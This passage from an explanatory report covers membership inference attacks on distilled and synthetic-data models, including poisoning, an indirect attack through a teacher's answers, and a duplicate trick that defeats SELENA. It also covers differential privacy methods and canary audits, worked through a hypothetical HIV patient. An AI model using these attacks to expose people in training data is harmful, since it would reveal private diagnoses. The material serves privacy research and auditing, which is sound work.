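The CIFAR-10 figures are the totals after the researchers removed duplicates.

The attack has two versions. In the transfer version, the attacker trains only shadow teachers, fits the two curves to their answers, and then applies those curves to the real student. This works to the extent that a student's answers resemble its teacher's. In the end-to-end version, each shadow teacher labels the student inputs, a shadow student trains on those labels, and the attacker fits the curves to the shadow students' answers. This accounts for whatever distillation loses or distorts, but the attacker must know which inputs the real student trained on.

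Distillation lowered the attack's average success but gave some records little protection. Jagielski and colleagues calculated how often the attack judged each record's membership correctly across more than 1,000 models, first for teachers and then for students. For the 5% of records that distillation protected least, this rate fell from teachers to students by less than 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, less than 5 on Purchase-100 and less than 4 on Texas-100. If the attack was right about one of these CIFAR-10 photographs 90% of the time with the teacher, it was still right more than 82% of the time with the student.

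On CIFAR-10, 5% of the teacher's records is 1,500 photographs, but not all of them were highly exposed. If the attack judged a record correctly only 53% of the time in the teacher, its accuracy on that record can fall by just 3 points before it is guessing, so the record belongs to this group however well distillation works. Measurement error of about 1.5 points in each rate will also have put some records in the group by chance. Jagielski and colleagues report that exposure in the teacher varied widely within the group, so some of its records were easy to attack before distillation and remained so afterwards. The records most exposed in the teacher also tended to be the most exposed in the student.

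### How a parrot reached a student that never saw it

The student could have learned about the private records only through the teacher's answers on other inputs. Jagielski and colleagues tested this route with an indirect attack, in which the attacker uses only those answers and never queries any model on the target record.

The attacker again trains shadow teachers with and without the target, and records their answers on every student input. For each input there are two curves, one for teachers that trained on the target and one for teachers that did not. The attacker compares the real teacher's answer on that input with both curves and multiplies the resulting ratios:

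score for the target = product, over the student inputs, of (height of the "with" curve ÷ height of the "without" curve)

In this simple form the attack did no better than chance, but two changes made it work. The researchers looked at the teacher's logit for the target's label, even when the input belonged to a different class. They also kept only the ten inputs on which the "with" and "without" averages differed most. On CIFAR-10, the attack then found 0.1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.01%. That share is small, but it is ten times what guessing would achieve.

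One target was a photograph of a red parrot with the label "bird". The attack used the answers on ten other photographs and was right 73% of the time about whether the parrot had been in the teacher's training data. Only two of the ten showed birds. The others showed different subjects in similar reds, and a teacher trained on the parrot gave these slightly higher scores for "bird". The attack was right 78% of the time for another target, a yellow car, and 74% for a third, a yellow truck. For both of these, almost all of the most informative photographs belonged to the target's own class.

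A hospital's teacher model could reveal in the same way that Varga's record was in its training data. If her record combines HIV with an uncommon set of other conditions, training on it might slightly raise the probability the model assigns to HIV for public case reports that share those conditions. A reviewer could read every case report and every answer without finding anything about her.

The indirect attack was weaker than the attacks on the student. It treats each of the teacher's answers as separate evidence and keeps only ten. Training combines thousands of answers into one function, which the attacker can then query about the parrot itself. An attacker who has the inputs and answers could also train a student on them and attack that student. A hospital that publishes the teacher's answers therefore gives an attacker at least as much information as one that publishes only the student.

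### What raised and lowered the risk

In this experiment, removing near-copies of the teacher's records from the student's inputs made those records harder to detect, and the student's accuracy rose slightly, from about 87.5% to 88%.

An attacker may also be able to add data to the teacher's training set. Jagielski and colleagues added examples with deliberately wrong labels, a technique called poisoning, which can make a model's response to a target record more distinctive. This increased exposure in the teacher, and exposure through the teacher's answers increased with it, so distillation did not remove the effect.

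Temperature had a modest effect. When the researchers lowered it from 4 to 0.1, the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% fell to about a quarter of its earlier value, with little change in accuracy. They suggest that a low temperature removes information from the teacher's less probable answers. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had found that high temperatures protected members, but they tested temperatures up to 10, at which their student models lost accuracy. Borkar and colleagues also found less verbatim copying at higher temperatures. A hospital therefore cannot assume that the temperature that best prevents copying also best hides membership.

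Distilling on inputs from a different source increased the risk. The researchers distilled a CIFAR-10 teacher using photographs from CIFAR-100, which shares no classes with CIFAR-10. The student's accuracy fell from 88% to about 85%, and the attack became more successful. The teacher's predictions were less confident on unfamiliar photographs, and the more evenly spread probabilities carried more information about its training data. Choosing the photographs whose predictions had the lowest entropy, as Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had proposed, reduced the leakage, but the student still leaked more than one distilled on CIFAR-10 inputs. A hospital that distills on public case reports instead of its own notes could face the same problem if the reports describe very different patients.

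Distillation gave little protection to the student's own training inputs. Even without access to the real teacher, an attacker who trained substitutes for it identified about 1% of these inputs at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If the hospital distils on Varga's note, the data minimisation argument doesn't apply to her.

### Two distillation defences retested

Aerni and colleagues tested SELENA, the 25-model system that labels each record using only models that did not train on it. They put 500 canaries into CIFAR-10 and attacked only those. When the canaries were mislabelled photographs, the attack found 13.8% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, about twice the share for ordinary photographs. When each mislabelled photograph also had a correctly labelled duplicate in the pool, the share rose to 52.7%.

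The duplicate gets around SELENA's main protection. When the system labels the duplicate, it excludes the models that trained on the duplicate, but some of the remaining models trained on the mislabelled original. They give the duplicate the same wrong label, and the final model learns it. The rate was close to 50% because each duplicate had only an even chance of being in the training data. When the duplicates were always present, the attack was nearly perfect. Tang and colleagues had expected such pairs to be rare, but Aerni and colleagues found examples in CIFAR-10 itself. Hospital notes may contain many more, since doctors copy text from one visit to the next. To protect Varga, a hospital would have to label each of her notes using only models that trained on none of them.

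The other defence, data-free distillation, trains the student only on synthetic images that a generator produces with the teacher's help. It looked like one of the most private of the study's five defences when results were averaged over ordinary photographs. But on mislabelled canaries, the attack found 72.2% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the second-worst result. Earlier work had defended the method by showing that the synthetic images did not look like the private ones. The student must have learned about the wrong labels through the teacher's answers, which nobody can check by looking at the images.

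### How realistic is the attacker?

Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a strong attacker, who has the target records, similar data and, for the end-to-end attack, the student's inputs. The indirect attack used 4,000 shadow models, and they present it more as an explanation of the leak than as a practical threat. Their CIFAR-10 experiments involved almost 30,000 models, which took less than a week on one graphics processor only because each model trained in seconds. Repeating this with a large language model would take far more computation.

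Some of these requirements can be relaxed. The transfer attack doesn't need the student's inputs, and one set of shadow models can test every record. Carlini and colleagues found that their attack worked just as well when the shadow models and the target model shared no training records, although both sets of records came from the same source. They also built an offline version that uses only models trained without the target record, so the attacker can prepare before choosing whom to look for. It found at most 20% fewer members than the original attack at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The hospital has all the data it needs to run the strong attack before release. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) proposes a way to estimate a model's overall risk without training any comparison models, but that estimate would not identify the exposed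 patients.

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) raise the more serious objection that researchers usually test models that are far too confident about their training data, a problem a developer would fix anyway to get better predictions. They improved the target models' training, then repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 with 256 shadow models.

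| How the model was trained | Accuracy on new photographs | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original attack study | 93.6% | 10.3% |
| With stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% |
| With these measures, starting from a pretrained network | 97.0% | 0.5% |

The attacks in this table still had an unrealistic advantage because the researchers set the threshold using the target model's own members. In a separate test with a much stricter target of 0.001% false positives, they set the threshold from shadow models instead and assumed that one person in ten was a member. On average, the attack was then right about 91% of the records it flagged as members for the model in the second row and 71% for the model in the third, compared with 100% when the threshold came from the target model's own members. The attack flagged rather different records when the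 researchers repeated it with new training runs, although its ranking of records by exposure was more stable.

These results weaken the case against distillation without removing it. They concern models trained directly on the data, but a better-trained teacher should also produce a safer student, since exposure in the two tends to go together. However, the table's success rates are averages over all records, so they can't show that the most exposed person is safe. Aerni and colleagues detected the photograph 99.9% of the time over thousands of training runs, so chance in a single run can't explain that result. Their models had ordinary training, and the rate might be lower with the improvements that Jebreel and Sánchez recommend.

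The way researchers choose training data can also exaggerate the risk. They often draw every shadow model's data from one fixed pool, so the training sets overlap and the models vary less than they would with fresh data. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that when each model trains on half the pool, the measured variance can be only half its true value. The two curves then look too narrow and too easy to tell apart. By the paper's formula, a measured AUC of 0.84 could correspond to a true AUC of about 0.76. The real correction may be smaller, because part of the variation comes from randomness in training, which does not depend on the pool. Aerni and colleagues obtained the 99.9% figure by drawing half of a fixed pool. A comparison between teacher and student is less sensitive to this bias if it affects both.

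The models in Jagielski and colleagues' study were also very small, and larger ones are not necessarily safer. According to the Technical University of Munich (2026), Knolle's audit of medical models found that attacks became more successful as models grew larger and more complex. Studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues have since found membership signals in distilled language models as well.

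### When membership is the secret

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) argues that detecting membership, meaning that a person's record was in the training data, does not by itself show a privacy risk, especially if the data carry no names. It recommends checking what the attacker had to know. A test that needs a long medical history is less worrying than one that works from a few details, and success is much more serious when a detail, such as a unique diagnosis, identifies one patient. The paper also notes that membership can reveal where someone received care.

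It might matter little to Varga if an attacker learned that her record came from a general hospital, but an HIV clinic's patient list is also a list of diagnoses. The attacker might already know her age, medicines and other conditions from an insurance file that omits the HIV test, and need only learn whether she is on the clinic's list.

An unreliable test can still do harm. If one person in a hundred attends the clinic, and only 43% of the people the test flags do, then Varga, once flagged, is 43 times as likely to attend as the average person. She can plausibly deny it, but an insurer or employer may not wait for proof. Jebreel and Sánchez accept that such results can be used to pick out people for further investigation.

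Knolle and colleagues found that being in a model's training data can affect patients even when nobody attacks the model. For each dataset of heart traces, chest X-rays or health records, they trained 200 models, each on past records from a random half of the patients. They then compared the predictions of models trained with and without a patient's past records on that patient's later records, which no model had trained on. In one set of emergency department records, a patient's inclusion significantly changed the predictions of one type of model for 2.25% of later records. Most changes were small, but across the datasets some exceeded 70 percentage points, and some appeared in heart traces taken more than 25 years after the last training record.

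The changes shifted predictions towards the patient's earlier state of health. When patients returned with a new condition, models trained on their healthy records were more likely to miss it. The number of missed diagnoses was modest, and the study simulated deployment without doctors. Hospitals would struggle to identify the returning patients at risk because they remove names from training data. The study did not include distilled students, but the parrot experiment suggests how a student could learn the error from its teacher. Training on the parrot changed the teacher's answers about photographs that merely resembled it, and a patient's new heart trace usually resembles the old ones much more closely.

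## The case that only differential privacy settles the matter

Both sides so far rely on evidence from attacks, but nobody can run every attack, and some of the best may not have been invented yet. Differential privacy replaces the search for leaks with a proof about the procedure that produced the model or dataset. The proof covers every possible attack and every person in the data, however unusual. On the strictest view, a hospital needs such a proof before it can tell Varga that a release is safe for her.

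### The definition

Two datasets are neighbours if they are identical except that one contains an extra record. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a practical guide written mainly by researchers at Google, give the standard definition. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

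Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

The privacy budget, ε (epsilon), limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome. The largest change allowed is a factor of e^ε, which is 1.105 at ε = 0.1 and 2.72 at ε = 1. A second number, δ (delta), is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. Ponomareva and colleagues advise setting δ below one divided by the number of records.

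This limits membership inference directly. Suppose an attacker studies the hospital's release and then either does or does not accuse Varga of being in the data. Let S contain all the releases that would lead to an accusation. The probability of S is the attack's true positive rate for Varga if her note was in the data, and its false positive rate if it was not. Therefore

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

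At ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can detect a given patient's presence in the data more than about 0.27% of the time, even if the attacker knows every other patient's note. The limit applies to each patient separately, so one patient can't be highly exposed while the average risk stays low. The "name and shame" defence fails differential privacy at any ε, because an attack on its target has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero.

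### Why the protection carries over to the student

Suppose the hospital trains its teacher with a differentially private procedure M. Let g be anything that happens to the teacher afterwards without further access to the records, such as writing synthetic notes, training a student on them, and distilling that student into another. Take any set T of final results, and let S be the set of teachers that g turns into a result in T. Then

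Pr[g(M(D)) in T] = Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ = e^ε × Pr[g(M(D′)) in T] + δ

The two equalities hold because the final result lies in T exactly when the teacher lies in S. If g uses its own random numbers, as training does, the argument holds for each fixed choice of them and therefore on average.

Researchers call this property post-processing. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) notes that anyone can reuse a model trained with differential privacy any number of times without further privacy loss, so a hospital needs to apply the protection only once, during training. The data processing inequality gives a weaker guarantee. It shows only that a student model contains no more information about the records than its teacher, and a teacher trained without differential privacy may contain a great deal.

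The proof fails if a later step uses the records again. A hospital might, for example, generate a large set of synthetic notes and keep those that most resemble the real ones. That comparison uses the real notes, so it needs its own noise and share of the privacy budget. For a total ε of 10, Ponomareva and colleagues suggest allocating 9 to training the generator and 1 to the selection. The proof also doesn't cover distillation on the original notes, even if the teacher is private.

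### Adding noise while the generator trains

The most common way to make a generator private is to train it with DP-SGD, a modified version of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm. The correction a single note contributes to a training step is called its gradient. In ordinary training a gradient can be any size, so an unusual note such as Varga's may strongly influence a step.

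DP-SGD shrinks every gradient longer than a fixed length C to exactly that length. It then adds Gaussian noise to the sum before dividing by the batch size, B:

change in parameters = −η × ( sum of clipped gradients + noise ) / B

Here η is the learning rate, and the noise has a standard deviation of σC for each parameter. With σ = 1, Varga's note can shift the sum by at most one standard deviation of the noise. If the hospital draws batches of about 500 at random from 10,000 notes, hers is used in only about one step in twenty, which lowers the privacy loss further. Training takes many steps, so developers use accounting software to calculate the total privacy loss.

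Large batches help because the noise stays the same while the sum of useful gradients grows. They also increase the computation needed for training, as does calculating and clipping a separate gradient for every note. Developers usually begin with a model already trained on public text, so that it has less to learn from the private notes.

### Counting the votes of separate teachers

PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), devised by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, adds the noise to the teachers' answers instead. An organisation divides its records into separate groups and trains an ordinary teacher on each. To label a public input, it counts how many teachers predict each label, adds noise to the counts, and releases only the label with the highest noisy count. A student then trains on the public inputs and these labels. PATE is therefore a type of hard distillation with a formal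 guarantee.

Suppose the hospital has 250 teachers and keeps all of Varga's notes in one group. It asks whether a published case report describes a patient with HIV, and 180 teachers predict yes while 70 predict no. The hospital adds noise to each count from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. With a noise scale of b = 20 and a gap of d = 110 votes, the probability that the losing label wins is

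¼ × (2 + d/b) × e^(−d/b) = 0.0077

Removing Varga's notes can change only one teacher's prediction. If the votes become 179 to 71, the gap falls to 108 and the probability rises to 0.0084, 1.09 times its previous value. In general, moving one vote lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1. This total change of 2, divided by the noise scale of 20, gives ε = 0.1. The ratio of 1.09 is within the factor of 1.105 that this ε permits.

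One label therefore reveals almost nothing about Varga, but a student needs many. The simplest way to total the cost is to add up the epsilons. For a large number of queries, k, a result called advanced composition gives a lower total in exchange for a small extra failure probability, δ′:

total ε = √(2k × ln(1/δ′)) × ε + k × ε × (e^ε − 1)

The table applies both methods to the example, with δ′ = 0.00001. Both totals are valid, so the hospital can quote the smaller one.

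| Labels released | Simple sum | Advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 25.7 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 153 |

To release 1,000 labels with a total privacy loss of about 5.8, the hospital would have to raise the noise scale to 63, and the losing label in the example would then win 16% of the time. With 1,000 teachers whose votes split in the same proportions, it would win only 0.2% of the time, but each teacher would have a quarter as many notes to learn from. The hospital could also use an analysis that counts less privacy loss when the teachers largely agree, but the guarantee would then depend on the hospital's dataset, whereas the standard one holds for any dataset.

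Text is harder because each token requires another query. Recent methods put different private notes in separate prompts to one pretrained model, rather than training separate teachers, and add noise when combining its next-token predictions. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that 1,000 private examples yield only about 25 synthetic texts of 200 tokens each at ε = 10. Some newer versions also run the model without any private notes, and use privacy budget only where the predictions with and without the notes differ.

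### Choosing among texts that a public model wrote

Private Evolution avoids training on the notes altogether. Researchers first developed it for images, and the version for text is called Aug-PE. It works as follows:

1. A public model writes a pool of imaginary notes from a prompt that contains no private information.
2. Software converts the real and imaginary notes into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together.
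3. Each real note adds one vote to the imaginary note nearest to it.
4. The hospital adds Gaussian noise to the vote counts and keeps the imaginary notes with the highest totals.
5. The public model rewrites each of these several times. The originals and the rewrites form the next pool, and the process repeats from step 2.

Varga's note can change only one vote in each round. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (Ma and Rajtmajer, 2026) tested Aug-PE on 8,948 Reddit posts, using noise with a standard deviation of 1.07 votes for ε = 4 and 3.68 votes for ε = 1, so a candidate text generally needs votes from several real texts to stand out. The hospital also never sends a real note to the company that runs the public model, which it would have to do if it used that model to rewrite its records.

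Private Evolution can only select from text that the public model can generate. The hospital has to design good prompts without showing anyone a real note, and a model trained on little text from the hospital's field will generate poor candidates. Ponomareva and colleagues still prefer it for datasets of under 5,000 records and for ε below 1. They recommend DP-SGD for larger datasets.

### Privacy as a claim about the process

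A synthetic note about a 41-year-old woman on antiretroviral drugs is harmless if the woman is fictional, but a disclosure if the note reproduces Varga's record from the training data. The text is the same in both cases, so reading it can't show which happened. In *Position: Privacy Is a Claim, Not a Property of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) object to inferring privacy from appearances, such as the absence of names or exact copies. They argue that calling synthetic data private is a scientific claim about what an attacker could infer, and that anyone who makes it has to support it with evidence others can challenge.

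A review of papers accepted in 2024 and 2025 at three leading machine-learning and language conferences found that many of those using synthetic data mentioned privacy without testing or proving it. At one of the conferences in 2025, only a small minority of the papers using synthetic data backed their privacy claims with a formal guarantee or an attack. The review also covered seven commercial tools and listed just one as having a quantifiable differential privacy guarantee. One supplier relied on security certificates, which cover how a company handles data but don't measure what its synthetic records reveal.

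Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung propose that anyone claiming privacy should specify the attacker, state which risks the claim leaves out, and supply at least one kind of evidence. That evidence can be a differential privacy guarantee with its ε, an attack-based audit, or a report that breaks risk down by group. Their position is less strict than the view that only a mathematical guarantee counts. They would ask for no proof from a hospital that used synthetic data only to reduce the number of people who handle real notes, as long as it did not call the data private.

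They also warn that δ may matter most to people with rare records. For example, a procedure could publish the hospital's most unusual note with probability δ and otherwise publish nothing. It would satisfy the definition with ε = 0, although one patient would bear the whole risk. Gaussian noise doesn't fail in this all-or-nothing way, but the definition alone allows mechanisms that do. A hospital should therefore keep δ very small and explain where it comes from.

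### What the noise costs

The most common objection is that private models are not good enough to use. Ma and Rajtmajer generated synthetic versions of the Reddit posts, which concerned financial hardship, and trained a small language model on each set. The table shows how often each model predicted the next word correctly.

| Method | Model that wrote the text | No noise | ε = 4 | ε = 2 | ε = 1 |
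|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | DistilGPT2 | 17.9% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| DP-SGD | GPT-2 | 24.4% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Aug-PE | GPT-4o-mini | 19.9% | 32.2% | 31.8% | 32.3% |
| Aug-PE | Phi-4 | 29.4% | 34.6% | 34.7% | 34.5% |

DP-SGD produced largely incoherent text at all three privacy levels. Aug-PE scored no worse at ε = 1 than at ε = 4. It scored higher with noise than without, which suggests that other differences between the runs affected its scores more than the noise did.

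The comparison between the two methods is uneven because Aug-PE used much more capable models than DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, which are small and old. The dataset was also small for DP-SGD, which typically needs at least tens of thousands of records, according to Ponomareva and colleagues. With enough data, the ranking can reverse. They cite a medical imaging experiment in which a classifier trained on Private Evolution's output was 79.6% accurate at ε = 7.6, while a specialised DP-SGD approach reached 91.1% at ε = 10. They also describe a 2025 method that gives a 140-million-parameter generator a topic for each text. Its output was as good as, or slightly better than, that of a privately trained model about ten times larger.

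These results answer part of the objection. A large hospital group may be able to train a useful model under a guarantee that is too strict for a single clinic. But some loss is unavoidable when ε is small, because the definition also limits what a model can learn from a small group. At ε = 0.1, removing five patients can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.65. If only those five have a particular disease, the model can learn very little about it from their notes.

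Because of this drawback, developers are tempted to apply the guarantee to only one step. In Ma and Rajtmajer's own method, RPSG, one model writes five condensed versions of each private post, and noise is added when choosing among them. A second model expands the chosen version into a new post. RPSG's accuracy was 21% to 36% at the three privacy levels, far above DP-SGD on the same small models. But the formal guarantee covers only the choice of version, not the finished text. All five versions come from the private post, so the noise can't hide what they have in common. In an example produced without noise, the synthetic post kept the original author's unusual combination of family circumstances and money problems. A later filter also compares the synthetic posts with the real ones without adding noise.

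The evidence for RPSG's privacy therefore comes from tests. In one experiment without selection noise, three membership tests separated members from non-members perfectly. After a filter removed the synthetic posts that looked most memorised, their AUCs fell to between 0.47 and 0.53, close to guessing. A supporter of differential privacy would reply that a filter designed around one sign of memorisation may do nothing against an attack that uses another.

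### When epsilon is large

Ponomareva and colleagues describe ε ≤ 1 as strong protection and ε ≤ 10 as reasonable. Academic papers and commercial products widely use values between 1 and 10 because large language models usually perform too poorly at lower ones. The inequality for membership inference shows that these values guarantee little. The table gives the highest true positive rate that the definition permits at a false positive rate of 0.1%, ignoring the tiny contribution of δ.

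| ε | e^ε | Highest permitted true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.27% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

At ε = 8, a hospital could keep its differential privacy guarantee to Varga and still release something that let an attacker identify her as a member of the training data almost every time.

Defenders reply that real attacks succeed far less often than the bound allows. The proof assumes an attacker who knows every other record, and for DP-SGD it holds even if the attacker sees every intermediate version of the model, while the public may see only synthetic text. In Zhao and colleagues' ranking test, for example, no canary's drug ranked first after differentially private training with an ε of 8.

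Accepting this reply means admitting that, when ε is 8, confidence in the release comes mostly from failed attacks, which is the kind of evidence that proponents of the strict view reject. Ponomareva and colleagues strongly encourage developers who use ε in this range to run attacks as well, for example with canaries, and to remove identifiers before training. The formal bound is still somewhat useful as a limit on how far one record can influence the model, but it isn't enough to settle the matter on its own.

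The stated ε may also be wrong. The usual calculation for DP-SGD assumes that the software selects each record independently for every batch. Most software instead shuffles the records and works through them in order, which can make the true ε up to four times the reported one, so a reported 8 could be as high as 32. Researchers have also found programming errors in several PATE-based image and table generators that weakened or invalidated their guarantees. An audit can catch such mistakes, so even a hospital with a small ε has reason to run one.

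### One person with many records

Differential privacy protects whatever the developer counts as one record. If a record is a single note, the guarantee limits how much adding or removing that note can change the probability of any outcome, while Varga's other notes stay in the dataset. If she has 20 notes, each protected at ε = 0.5, removing all of them could multiply that probability by up to e^10 (e^0.5 for each note), so her protection as a person is only ε = 10. A developer who splits notes into paragraphs can report a smaller ε per record without protecting her any better.

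Ponomareva and colleagues therefore recommend making the person the unit of protection wherever possible. The simplest way is to cap the number of notes per patient and divide the privacy budget among them. If each patient has an ε of 10, each note gets 2 with five notes, or 0.5 with twenty. For DP-SGD, more exact accounting gives better results than this division, and another version of the method clips each patient's combined gradient. In PATE, the hospital can give all of a patient's notes to the same teacher, as in the example above. In Private Evolution, it can scale down the votes from each patient's notes so that together they count for no more than one vote.

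All these methods require the hospital to know which notes belong to whom. If Varga appears under two patient numbers, her ε doubles, which measurably weakens her protection but doesn't eliminate it. Few published results on private text address this problem. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, most papers don't state their unit of protection, so their epsilons are hard to compare.

### Facts in other people's records

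Making the person the unit of privacy only partly solves the problem, because Varga's diagnosis may also appear in her brother's family history and her partner's notes, which remain when her own records are removed. If five patients' records contain the diagnosis and each patient has a guarantee of ε = 1, the guarantee for the diagnosis itself is only ε = 5. A secret that appears in hundreds of people's records has practically no formal protection.

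One reply is to assign each document to everyone it concerns and then limit the number of documents per person. Ponomareva and colleagues describe algorithms that do this for emails, which belong to both senders and recipients. Hospital notes are harder to assign, since a doctor may write "sister has HIV" without naming the sister. Ideally, the unit of protection would be the secret itself, but no software can reliably find every secret and everywhere it appears. Removing names and other identifiers before training gives some additional protection, so the guide recommends it alongside differential privacy.

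Some disclosures about Varga don't depend on her being in any record. If an insurer knows which drugs she takes, a model trained on other patients may reveal that people who take that combination usually have HIV. Differential privacy permits this inference, because the insurer could have made it even if she had never visited the hospital.

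## What released synthetic data reveals about the people behind it

If a hospital publishes only synthetic notes and keeps the generator private, an attacker has only the published file and what they already know about Varga. Before publishing the file, the hospital can search it for copies of real records. Ponomareva and colleagues describe this as the most direct way to audit synthetic data, though they consider auditing data, rather than models, a young field. Such a search can mislead because it counts some coincidences as leaks and misses information that reached the file in another form.

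### Matches that happen by chance

Suppose the search finds Varga's telephone number in the synthetic notes. A generator that has learned the local area code and the usual length of a telephone number will sometimes produce a real patient's number by accident, even if it never trained on that patient's notes. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026) calls this a phantom disclosure.

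One audit of synthetic patient data resembles a controlled trial. A coin toss decides whether each patient's records go into a training half or a held-back half, and the hospital generates synthetic data from the training half only. The auditor lists the rare features in each half, such as a telephone number that belongs to one patient, and counts how many from each half appear in the synthetic data. Training on the hospital's notes cannot explain the matches from the held-back half, so their count estimates how many of the training matches are also accidental.

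In one test, the researchers fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, on half of a finance dataset full of fictitious personal details and had it write 100,000 synthetic records. Software found 763 personal details in the output that belonged to exactly one person in the original data, 492 from the training half and 271 from the half held back from training. A search of the training records alone would have counted all 492 as leaks. If chance produced about as many matches in the training half as in the held-back half, training accounts for only about 221 of them.

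A generator that learned nothing about individuals would be equally likely to match either half. Amin and colleagues reject that explanation when the number of training matches reaches

threshold = ℓ / 2 + √( ½ × ln(1/α) × Σ d² )

Here ℓ is the total number of matches, d is the number that belong to a given person, and the sum runs over everyone in the data. The second term grows when a few people supply many of the matches, because one coin toss applies to all of a person's matches. With the accepted chance of a false alarm, α, set at 5%, the threshold for the 763 matches is about 423, well below 492.

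| Synthetic data | Matches | From the training half | From the held-back half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, ordinary fine-tuning | 763 | 492 | 271 |
| Finance, differentially private fine-tuning (ε = 10) | 26 | 15 | 11 |
| Finance, rewritten records | 31 | 17 | 14 |
| Postings, rewritten records | 121 | 116 | 5 |

A Gemini model produced the rewritten records, one for each training record, with instructions to leave out personal information and avoid the original sentences. The few matches in the finance data give no evidence of a leak. In the Postings dataset, however, almost every match came from a rewritten record.

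An imbalance that large can also show that a stated privacy guarantee is false. If a fair coin decides which records go into the training half, ε-differential privacy keeps that half's expected share of matches to at most 1/(1 + e^−ε), which is 73% at ε = 1. Allowing for chance, the training share in Postings was at least 84%, which rules out any ε below about 1.6.

Searching for exact details misses paraphrases, so Amin and colleagues also compared meanings. They converted every record into an embedding and picked out the 5% of originals least like their neighbours. They then guessed whether each of these originals was in the training half from its similarity to the nearest synthetic record. The test had an AUC of 0.93 on rewritten *New York Times* reader comments and 0.86 on rewritten tweets. In one example, the synthetic version of a comment repeated the writer's argument about football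 titles won with drug cartels' money, mostly in new words.

These high scores are partly due to the rewriting method, which turns each original into one synthetic record with much the same meaning. A generator that learns from all the records and then writes new ones does not match each new record to an original. When the researchers tested fine-tuned generators the same way, the embedding test did little better than chance, with AUCs of 0.50 to 0.53. Matching copied strings worked better on the finance data, with an AUC of 0.63.

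The audit requires the training records, the held-back records and the synthetic data, so it suits a hospital checking its own release. It needs no canaries, extra models or access to the generator, but the hospital cannot use the held-back records to train the generator. A pass applies only to the features the auditor chose to look for, and a small shift spread over thousands of notes would leave no rare feature to match.

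### Scoring a canary from pairs of words

According to Amin and colleagues, Meeus and colleagues were the first to audit synthetic text without access to the model that generated it. Meeus's team planted canaries in two public datasets, SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) and AG News (short news items). They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, on the data and used it to generate synthetic text.

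Their best attack on the text counts how often each pair of adjacent words occurs in it. From these counts it calculates how probable the canary would be:

score = Σ log( (occurrences of the pair + 1) / (occurrences of its first word + V) )

The sum runs over the pairs in the canary, and V is the number of words in the vocabulary. Adding 1 keeps a pair that never occurs from reducing the whole probability to zero. If the generator trained on the canary, some of its word pairs should become slightly more common in the synthetic text and raise the score. Some canaries would score well even if the generator had not trained on them, so Meeus and colleagues also generated comparison datasets from shadow models.

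For canaries that resembled the rest of the training data, the attack had an AUC of 0.74 on SST-2 and 0.68 on AG News. An attacker who could query the fine-tuned model reached 0.91 and 0.99 on the same canaries. A canary had to appear in the training data 8 to 16 times as often to be as exposed through the synthetic text as through the model.

Publishing only the synthetic text therefore protected people considerably in these tests, but it did not hide repeated records. If doctors copied a sentence about Varga's HIV status across 16 notes, someone with only the synthetic data might detect it as easily as someone who could query the generator would detect a sentence from one or two notes.

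### Canaries that a generator memorises but never writes

An audit that uses weak canaries can make a release look safer than it is. Ponomareva and colleagues explain that weak canaries make for a weak attack, which gives an estimate of the leak that is too low to be informative. Auditors of models usually get the strongest signal from canaries very unlike the rest of the data. A model is unlikely to give a string of unrelated words a high probability unless it trained on them, so a high probability is good evidence that it did.

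Meeus and colleagues found that these canaries work badly when the attacker sees only synthetic text. The generator had memorised them but seldom wrote anything like them. The reason lies in how a language model produces text, one token after another:

P(whole canary) = P(opening) × P(ending, given the opening)

Training on a canary, a record planted to test memorisation, can make the generator almost certain to follow the canary's opening with its ending, but the generator must produce the opening first. Suppose a hospital generates 100,000 notes. One canary has an opening so odd that the generator would produce it once in ten billion notes. The published file will almost certainly not contain that canary's ending, even if the generator has memorised it perfectly. Another canary has an opening that appears in one generated note in a hundred, and the generator follows it with the canary's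 unusual ending 1% of the time. On average the file will contain ten copies of that ending, although the generator memorised it far less well.

The researchers therefore designed canaries with an ordinary opening and an unusual ending. These modestly improved the attack's average ranking of canaries, measured by AUC. They did not raise the share of members found at a false positive rate of 1%, which counts only the attack's most confident predictions.

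Patients' notes often begin with stock sentences and then give rare details. A follow-up note on Varga might open with the same sentences as a thousand others and then record a rare combination of drugs. An audit that plants only random strings would underestimate her exposure.

### Training a second model on the synthetic data

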